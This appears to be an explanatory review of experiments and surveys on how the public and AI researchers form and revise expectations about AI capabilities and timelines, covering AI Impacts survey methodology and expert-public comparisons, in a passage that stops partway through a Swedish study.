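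How hard a task is for humans mattered less in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). In its three experiments, participants watched sequences of images in which an AI marked people near railway tracks, and then rated its performance. They rated the AI about 30 points lower when it missed a person who was barely visible, and about 12 points lower still when the person was easy to see. They rated it no higher for finding all of fifteen people than for finding one. Whether the AI made a mistake therefore affected ratings more than whether a human might have made the same mistake. That is a defensible way to judge a safety system, since a train can injure a person who was hard to see.

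### Using AI for oneself

People can use a system without learning how well it works. Yu, Cheng and colleagues' *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) studied 2,691 people doing simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. People predicted that a chatbot would save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier tasks, using the chatbot took about ten seconds longer than working alone, mostly because people had to write or paste a request and then read the reply.

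In the last of their three studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with the chatbot or alone. People who had used the chatbot then chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The chatbot users were also more convinced that it was faster, possibly because they never saw how long the same tasks would have taken them without it.

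Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, studied how using AI affects people's wider beliefs. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a difficult text. They asked the other 537 to work without it.

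Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs or more hostile to AI, although the researchers had predicted both. On average, the two groups were equally likely to expect to lose their jobs within five years to technology or to someone better at using it. The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

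The average combines different results for men and women. Among women, the share who feared losing their jobs to someone with better technical skills was 13% in the control group and 7% in the ChatGPT group. Among men, it was 8% and 10%. All participants already had an account, though 23% said they never used it, so the results may understate the effect of a first encounter.

Answers to the question about losing a job depend on both what people expect machines to be able to do and what they expect employers to decide, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT left people's expectations of AI's abilities unchanged. Someone could finish the tasks convinced that AI would soon do most office work and still expect to keep his job, perhaps because he had just learned to use AI.

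Workers can also experience AI as a manager. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers randomly assigned workers on Mechanical Turk to a job paying $3 or one paying $1, but told each worker that either an algorithm or a member of staff had made the decision. In a seemingly unrelated survey four to seven days later, 1,502 workers said whether they supported using algorithms to make decisions about parole, food stamps, police patrols and other public matters.

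Having an algorithm as a manager made almost no difference to the workers' answers, whether it had given them the better job or the worse one. They had noticed the algorithm, since those it managed were less satisfied and put in less effort. Reading favorable comments about AI did change their views slightly. Days later, workers who had been assigned to classify such comments from experts were more supportive of algorithms than workers who had classified comments about fashion, by 0.043 to 0.045 points on a standardized scale.

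This may be because the workers saw only one decision by the algorithm and could not tell whether it was good. The comments contained arguments that applied directly to public policy. The survey asked what the workers wanted governments to do, not what they thought algorithms could do.

### Forecasts, warnings and a talk at Harvard

Some researchers have given people forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive instead of showing them a system. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarizes one such experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machines to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would automate their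 own and other people's jobs, and reported how worried they were.

The forecasts hardly changed when people expected automation to come or which policies they supported. The summary gives no effect sizes, and it is inconsistent about worry, stating both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly, perhaps because people found it more believable. If participants did not believe the 2026 forecast, the experiment does not show how they would react if they came to believe it.

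Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, compared the effects of wording and content. They gave most of their 815 US participants neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of this group read a version that described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think," and the other half read one without such language. The two versions had much the same effect on readers' opinions. This result is compatible with the finding about Morgan and the black box, because participants in that experiment watched an AI's results rather than reading a description of it.

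Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Afterward they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong, but this comparison had no control group. On a combined measure of whether AI would or should replace human workers, the data were seven times more likely if the articles had no effect than if they had one. The evidence was inconclusive for the questions in that measure about whether AI would equal doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, so it is unclear whether the articles changed what readers expected AI to be able to do.

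*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people at a Harvard talk on March 11, 2026, taken before and after the event. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Both surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could develop it without much outside interference.

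Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

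The audience was unusual to begin with. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance in answer to a similar question. The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of answering the same question twice or feeling pressure to agree with a speaker in the room. Still, most people gave the same answer again after an hour of discussion, so any such pressure must have been limited. The audience heard arguments about what future AI might do but did not see any AI perform.

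### Attitudes and feasibility expectations

Most of these studies did not ask people when a machine would be able to do something. The table separates the questions that come closest to asking this from questions about feelings, trust or policy.

| Study | Closest measure of a feasibility expectation | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Present ability at trivia | None |
| Vafa and colleagues | Present ability to answer a question | None |
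| Dreyfuss and Raux | Present ability at school mathematics | Choice of AI or person; trust in a chatbot |
| Train experiments | None | Rating of performance |
| Yu and colleagues | Time that present AI saves | Later use of AI |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Job loss within five years, which also depends on employers | Attitudes; policy preferences |
| Algorithmic managers | None | Support for algorithms in public policy |
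| Menon and Zhang | When machines will automate jobs | Worry; policy preferences |
| Hou and colleagues | Whether AI will equal doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years | Attitudes; confidence in testing |
| Kestin and Soares | None | Estimated risk of catastrophe; priorities |

The experiments in which people observed an AI's results asked only about present ability or quality. Menon and Zhang, and Hou and colleagues, asked about the future, but their participants only read texts. Haslberger and colleagues came closest to doing both. Their participants used a real system and then answered a question about the next five years, but it was about employment.

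In a trial registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show each of 1,500 people a video and then ask what they expected to happen to jobs and incomes. The video would be about how technology replaces workers, how it makes workers more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics. These videos explain economic ideas and do not demonstrate what an AI system can do.

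Researchers could measure how a demonstration changes people's AI timelines by randomly assigning participants to four groups. One group would watch a recording of an AI agent completing a difficult task, the second would watch the same recording and learn how often the agent fails, the third would use the agent themselves, and the fourth would watch an unrelated video. For the task in the recording, an easier task and an unrelated one, all participants would then say whether AI can do it now, when it will be able to, and whether employers will use AI for it. Researchers would ask about hope and worry separately. They could check the answers about present ability immediately by running the agent on all three tasks.

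Small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades, so half the participants should give the year by which they think success has a 50% chance, and the other half should give the chance of success by a stated year. The researchers should ask again a month later to see whether any effect lasts. They should also include AI specialists and report their answers separately.

Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose half the control group expects AI to do a task within five years, and a demonstration raises this share to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 for the four groups. That total is more than twice the size of any exposure experiment described here.

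## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972 to 2024

Most participants in the exposure experiments were members of the public. Evidence of what AI researchers expect comes mainly from surveys. The earliest known survey dates from 1972, and since 2016 AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions four times.

### The 1972 poll

The first poll was taken in 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field answered questions about its future, including how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Donald Michie, of the University of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence, published the results in *Nature* in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (Michie, 1973).

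Michie presented the answers in a graph, which Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read as 0 for 5 years, 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50 years. They label these figures as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. If so, 29% of respondents expected such a machine within 20 years, 31% chose 50 years, and 40% expected a longer wait. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers, so the shares may differ by a point or two.

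The median answer in 1972 was 50 years, even though early AI researchers have a reputation for expecting too much too soon. Grace points out that the expected wait was shorter in almost every survey between then and 2015, usually 30 to 40 years. MIRI's collection of written predictions contains only eleven others from before 1980, so the people who answered the 1972 poll far outnumber those whose published forecasts gave the field its reputation.

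By 1972 researchers had seen machine translation fail and had spent sixteen years finding out how hard their other problems were. Some of them may have shared Herbert Simon's confidence in 1960 and later lost it, so the poll doesn't show that researchers had always been cautious. The respondents also seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so a person who expected to wait 35 years may have picked 50. Michie did not explain how the 67 respondents were chosen, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he may not have run the poll himself. Even so, the poll is better evidence of what researchers believed in the early 1970s than the 15-year estimate that Life magazine attributed to them.

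Michie warned that such forecasts had no objective basis and that he could only record opinions. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Some apparently took the risk seriously even though they thought it was decades away.

### Conference polls, 2006 to 2013

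Several of the polls that followed the long gap after 1972 covered only the people at one conference. In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI's founding workshop, where the audience voted with wireless devices. The audience included all the surviving participants of the original workshop, as well as graduate students and a few theorists.

One question was when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose more than 50 years, 50 chose never, and 23 (19%) chose 50 years or less. On the same day, 89 people answered a question about when scientists would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought. Of these, 44 (49%) chose 50 years or less and 19 (21%) chose never. A person could consistently give both answers, because understanding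 how to simulate thought comes before building a complete simulation, but the two results taken separately give very different impressions of the audience.

Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished Dartmouth results from the organizers and summarized two smaller polls. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and the same chance of one doing Nobel-level research by 2045. In 2011, the median estimate among 35 people at another conference was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

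Müller and Bostrom conducted a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups for the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used the same term for a much more demanding standard that covers every task, not just most professions. Someone answering both questions should therefore give an earlier date for Müller and Bostrom's.

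| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All four | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People at the conferences on general intelligence, who attended because they thought the goal worth pursuing, supplied 42% of the answers and strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. The most-cited authors' median of 2050 better represents the opinion of leading technical researchers, but it comes from only 29 people. Many participants at the philosophers' conference, which had invited Hubert Dreyfus as a keynote speaker, distrusted large claims about AI, but the group's median was still slightly earlier than that of the most-cited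 authors.

Some answers are hard to reconcile. About 18% of responses to an earlier question included the option that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence. But only 4% of respondents answered "never" when asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of such intelligence existing.

### The AI Impacts series

Katja Grace has led four rounds of the AI Impacts survey. Her team writes individually to every researcher it can reach who published in certain leading outlets the previous year. The survey used two outlets in 2016 and 2022, the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and has used six since 2023.

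| Round | Outlets | Respondents | Response rate | Year of a 50% chance of HLMI | Year of a 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Some sources give 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey, as AI Impacts did at first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. The next shift was therefore 12 or 13 years, depending on the figure used.

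AI Impacts conducted the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 answers, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The report says the sample probably has too few researchers from the companies that build the most capable models, because those companies now publish less in the six outlets.

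Respondents gave the 2042 date two years ago, before anyone had seen the models of 2025 and 2026 or the mathematical proofs. The results came out so late that even specialists were using older ones. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), for example, gives 2047 as the date from the most recent large survey.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a much smaller poll from October 2026, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 22% thought that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. But the poll defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is easier to meet than the definition of HLMI because it leaves out physical work and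 cost. The results can't replace the 2042 date, but they are a reason to doubt that the researchers of 2024 would give the same answer now.

#### Who answers

In every round, most of the invited researchers did not respond. That would bias the results if people with short timelines were more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," and the team paid respondents, sent many reminders, and looked up details about many people who had not answered. Researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A balanced sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

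The team could check nationality and sex in this way, but not the beliefs of people who didn't respond. Its best evidence about enthusiasm is that only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

### How three answers become one forecast

Half the respondents, chosen at random, estimate the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, without drawing or seeing a curve.

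AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for any year. The curve is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose that Ana expects HLMI to have a 10% chance within 4 years, a 50% chance within 10 and a 90% chance within 20. Ben answers 5, 30 and 100 years, and Carla answers 15, 100 and 330. Gamma curves fit all three sets of answers closely and give these probabilities:

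| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 21% | 7% | 26% | 21% |
| 23 | 94% | 41% | 15% | 50% | 41% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% | 19% | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The group's forecast is a 50% chance within 23 years, though none of the three chose 23 years. If AI Impacts used the median probability instead of the average, the forecast would be 30 years. If it averaged their 50% dates, the forecast would be about 47 years, and Carla could raise that to almost 350 by changing her answer from 100 years to 1,000.

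In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data. Among respondents asked when full automation of labor (FAOL) would have a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. A few enormous answers raised the mean so much that averaging the years would be useless.

Choosing between the average and the median probability is harder. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. In his results, as in the example, the median gives lower probabilities than the average for early years and higher ones for late years. With the average, a minority with very short timelines can make the forecast earlier, which is reasonable if those people might know something but not if they are merely overconfident.

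He also found that the gamma curves fit some people's answers badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors hardly affect the combined forecast, but they could mislead anyone studying individual responses.

Researchers also disagree more than a single date suggests. In 2023, among those who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. They disagreed even more about FAOL. According to the fitted curves, one large group thought FAOL by 2080 or 2100 was almost impossible and another thought it was almost certain, so few people held the average opinion. Yet when AI Impacts asked some respondents how far they differed from the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered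 "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot."

### What the wording changes

Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether people are asked to name years or probabilities. In 2023, the combined answers of people who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those of people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The raw answers show the same inconsistency. The median person asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years, but the median person asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years said 30%. AI Impacts doesn't know which wording gives better forecasts, so it weights them equally to get the date of 2047.

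The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still. In the 2024 round it was 56 years (2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL), even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

Unlike the FAOL question, the HLMI question also includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents consider when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that they think would be among the last to become automatable. In 2023 the largest group of suggestions (91) was computer and mathematical occupations, which are close to the respondents' own. A person who has just thought of a very hard case may well give a later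 date for automating everything.

The gap may also arise because respondents assume that employers must have adopted the machines, although the question tells them to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment. If people who study forecasts professionally can misread the definition, researchers hurrying through a survey probably can too, but nobody has tested how much of the gap this explains.

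The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but in each round the wait for FAOL was about four times as long as the wait for HLMI. In the 2022 forecast, HLMI was 38 years away and FAOL 142. In 2024, they were 18 and 74 years away. Respondents had shortened both waits by roughly the same proportion without becoming any more consistent.

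Researchers' dates for FAOL have also moved earlier over a longer period. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 round, reports a median of 100 years for a 50% chance, compared with 70 in 2023. Answers to both questions therefore show that researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than they used to, but the FAOL answers do not put it in the 2040s.

Adamczewski found that the HLMI date gets far more publicity than the later one. He recommends combining the answers to both questions, which for the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. This uses all the data but doesn't make the underlying answers more coherent. If half the respondents misunderstood a question, averaging their answers with the others' would not show what they believed.

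### Did ChatGPT move the date by 13 years?

In the six years between the first two rounds, the HLMI date moved by only one year. It then moved by 13 years in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The small change in the 2022 round strengthens the evidence that ChatGPT affected the forecasts, because specialists could already use GPT-3 by then, and announcements that spring had already shortened forecasts on Metaculus.

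The wording of the questions also cannot explain a change this large. In 2023, the respondents who named probabilities gave the later forecast, but even they put HLMI 34 years away, slightly less than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

A change in the sample is a more serious alternative explanation. If people who published in the four outlets added in 2023 expected earlier dates, the survey's date would have moved even if nobody had changed their mind. AI Impacts found that the additional outlets had no notable effect on opinion. The sample is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shift, but the survey didn't follow the same individuals from one round to the next.

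ChatGPT's effect is much harder to separate from that of everything else that happened between the rounds. OpenAI released GPT-4, Google released Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and Anthropic released its first two Claude models. Thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Some of this might have happened later, or not at all, without ChatGPT, so ChatGPT could have influenced researchers indirectly. But they probably learned more about what AI could do from seeing GPT-4 than from seeing ChatGPT, because GPT-4's abilities were new to almost everyone.

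AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both rounds. Researchers moved their forecasts earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was only one year. They expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move, but the shift was still proportionally much smaller than the one in the forecast for AI doing all tasks, which moved 13 years out of 38. Respondents seem to have changed their minds about how quickly AI would get from these tasks to all the others. If ChatGPT had mainly shown them that machines were better at particular tasks than they had thought, the task forecasts should have moved more.

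Between October 2023 and December 2024, the forecast date for HLMI moved another five years earlier, although no product launch in that period was as famous as ChatGPT's. Researchers can evidently shorten their timelines in response to a series of smaller advances. To measure how much ChatGPT contributed to the previous 13-year shift, AI Impacts would have had to survey the same people shortly before and after its release, and again after GPT-4's.

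## Surveys that put the same questions to experts and the public

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades, so comparing a survey of researchers with a separate poll of the public is risky. A few teams have avoided this problem by asking both groups the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, reports that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at Anthropic, which published the study.

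### Anthropic and the American public

The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults between August 11 and 23, 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, from every department, between August 9 and 12. Both groups said when they expected AI to be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The researchers told them to ignore whether any company would use AI for the task, so the answers are predictions of what AI will be able to do.

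Experts and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, especially on the harder tasks, but had very different expectations for the next four years.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| How much of your own work could AI do by 2030? | 28% on average (workers) | 75% on average |
| Could AI do at least 80% of your work by 2030? | 5% yes (workers) | More than half yes |
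| Does a task that suits AI now take you a quarter of the time or less? | 26% yes (people who use AI at work) | 59% yes |

The researchers also put five of each person's answers into an economic model. The US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025. The median adult's answers implied that it would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%, a rate that would double it about every four and a half years. Respondents did not forecast growth themselves, and many would probably have been surprised by the model's result.

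*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the two polls differed. The adults belonged to an opt-in panel, meaning they had signed up to answer surveys online, and Morning Consult weighted their answers to match the population by age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. They could also answer "don't know," and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left these people out of the percentages. Including them would reduce the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, so their poll didn't measure how many were unsure.

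Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults the same questions between September 17 and 24. The share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen five points to 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. No other answer changed as much, and the growth rate implied by the median answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. With samples this large, chance alone can't explain a five-point rise, but two opt-in samples can differ in ways that weighting does not correct. OpenAI had announced its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem on September 8, which may have influenced some respondents. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came out too late to affect the answers.

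Anthropic benefits if people believe that AI will soon become much more capable. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) calls it a $1 trillion public company, and much of that value depends on what its future models will do. The company also wrote the questions and ran the staff poll. Peter McCrory, its chief economist and a co-author of the study, said Anthropic published the results because it is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its experience may show what will happen elsewhere. That is a reasonable argument for studying Anthropic, but it assumes other employers will follow the same path. The researchers state that the staff's answers are personal opinions, not company forecasts.

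### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which does not sell AI models, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The panel surveys many of the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes its 339 experts as including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations of their forecasts.

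Panelists typically answer a question with a number that they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. Often they also give a lower number, which they think the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below, and a higher number, which they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Many questions concern figures that somebody will eventually publish, such as the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of these problems by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

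These differences are large, but the two groups' answers overlap a great deal. If an expert and a member of the public are picked at random, the expert expects faster progress in about 58 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the groups had identical views. Experts also disagree with one another. The institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which it did in 2026. A quarter of the experts had given a chance above 81%, and another quarter a chance below 30%.

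#### Eight-hour tasks

In the panel's eighth survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked about METR's time horizon for software tasks. Panelists gave the longest horizon they expected at 80% success by the end of 2026, and the year they expected it to reach eight hours. The last column below shows how quickly the horizon would have to double to grow from the median forecast for the end of 2026 to eight hours by the end of the median year.

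| Group | Horizon by end of 2026 | Year of eight-hour horizon | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.7 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 3.2 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.8 years |

The public, for example, expected the horizon to grow from 3 to 8 hours in 11 years, which means doubling about every 7.8 years.

The three groups almost agreed about 2026, but their median estimates of when the horizon would reach eight hours differed by up to nine years. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so even the public expected it to double in about eight months. All three groups seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after that, and the public expected the greatest slowdown. The medians come from separate questions, so few individuals may have expected exactly this pattern. But as in Anthropic's results, people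 who agree about current AI can still disagree about how fast it will improve.

#### Forecasts of what the panel will say

No published figure could settle some of the panel's questions, including the one about AGI. Panelists therefore estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Those who thought this would happen also named a year. The median chance was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

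These are forecasts of opinion as well as technology. A panelist who believes that AI will meet the institute's definition in 2035, but that colleagues will take ten years to admit it, should answer 2045. The delay could be long, because people tend to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The same problem affects a question about whether the average panelist in 2030 would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues explain the wording, but then summarize the answers as a 23% chance that the world will most closely resemble the rapid scenario, when 23% is the chance that the panel will think it does.

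The year 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, and half of that chance falls by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. Judging from their other answers, the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. The 2050 date therefore differs from AI Impacts' 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in both definition and kind of probability.

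#### How the panel's views moved

The institute also asked about AI's impact in its first survey, in the summer of 2025, and again in its eighth. Panelists used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by how much they change society. Credit cards, a technology of the decade, are at level 7, electricity, a technology of the century, is at level 8, and agriculture is at level 9. Panelists gave a probability for each level AI might reach by 2040, and the institute averaged their answers into an expected level.

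Between the two surveys, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The superforecasters' average was closer to the public's in the first survey and closer to the experts' in the second. The gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times, so a change in who responded cannot explain the rise in their average forecasts, as it might in the AI Impacts surveys. About 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised their forecast by more than that and 11% lowered it by more. What they saw of AI in those nine months moved people in both directions, and the averages rose because slightly more of the large changes were upward.

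The scale measures effects on society, which depend on adoption and regulation as well as on what AI can do. A superforecaster could have moved from 7 to 8 after deciding that companies were adopting AI faster than expected, without changing any forecast of its abilities.

### Expected ability and expected benefit

A person can expect AI to become extremely capable and still dread the consequences. Survey questions about whether AI will be good for society therefore don't measure how capable people expect it to become, although journalists often report both kinds of expectation as optimism.

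For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and a separate sample of AI experts. Pew found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 35% expected a negative effect, compared with 15% of the experts. About half of the public took neither side, with 33% expecting equally good and bad effects and 16% unsure. Both groups wanted more personal control over how AI affects them and feared that government oversight would be too lax.

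Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the findings in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. According to the interview's summary, much of the public's worry comes from fears that AI will weaken human abilities and that people cannot control it. People can hold either fear without thinking AI is weak, and someone who fears an uncontrollable machine may expect more of it than an expert does.

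When LEAP asked its panel a similar question in the spring of 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected a positive effect over 20 years, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. Among the panel's public members, 42.0% did, compared with 17% of the public in Pew's survey. Pew's own polls in 2026 still showed far more concern than excitement, so public attitudes had not warmed enough to explain the difference. LEAP's public members were a different kind of sample and had been asked to think carefully about AI. The gap between experts and the public was 39 percentage points in Pew's survey and about 16 in LEAP's, so neither figure should be quoted alone.

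People who expect AI to change society less can still be more optimistic about its effects, and superforecasters are the clearest example. They expected slightly less change than the experts did, but 69.8% of them thought the effect would be positive, 12 percentage points more than among experts. On some questions about benefit, the experts' answers were closer to the public's than to the superforecasters'. For example, about two-thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of superforecasters.

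#### A German study of 71 scenarios

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments in AI. Each person rated a random 15 of them, judging separately how likely, how risky, how useful and how good or bad overall each one was.

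Experts thought the developments more likely, less risky, more useful and better overall than the public did. In their overall judgments, experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree about what AI would do and how dangerous it was, but disagree about whether they wanted it.

Experts and the public had similar views of AI diagnosing illnesses and of criminals using AI, but they differed over AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. Each expert rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so comparisons of single scenarios rest on only about 25 expert ratings on average. The likelihood ratings also reflect more than expectations of what AI will be able to do, since "AI creates many jobs" depends on employers and "AI considers humans as a threat" would depend on the machine's motives.

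#### What Swedes expected

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed only the public, but they asked directly about AI's abilities. In the summer and fall of 2024, they invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to respond online or on paper. Unlike the opt-in polls, this method could reach people who seldom use the internet, but only 1,026 people, about a quarter of those invited, replied.

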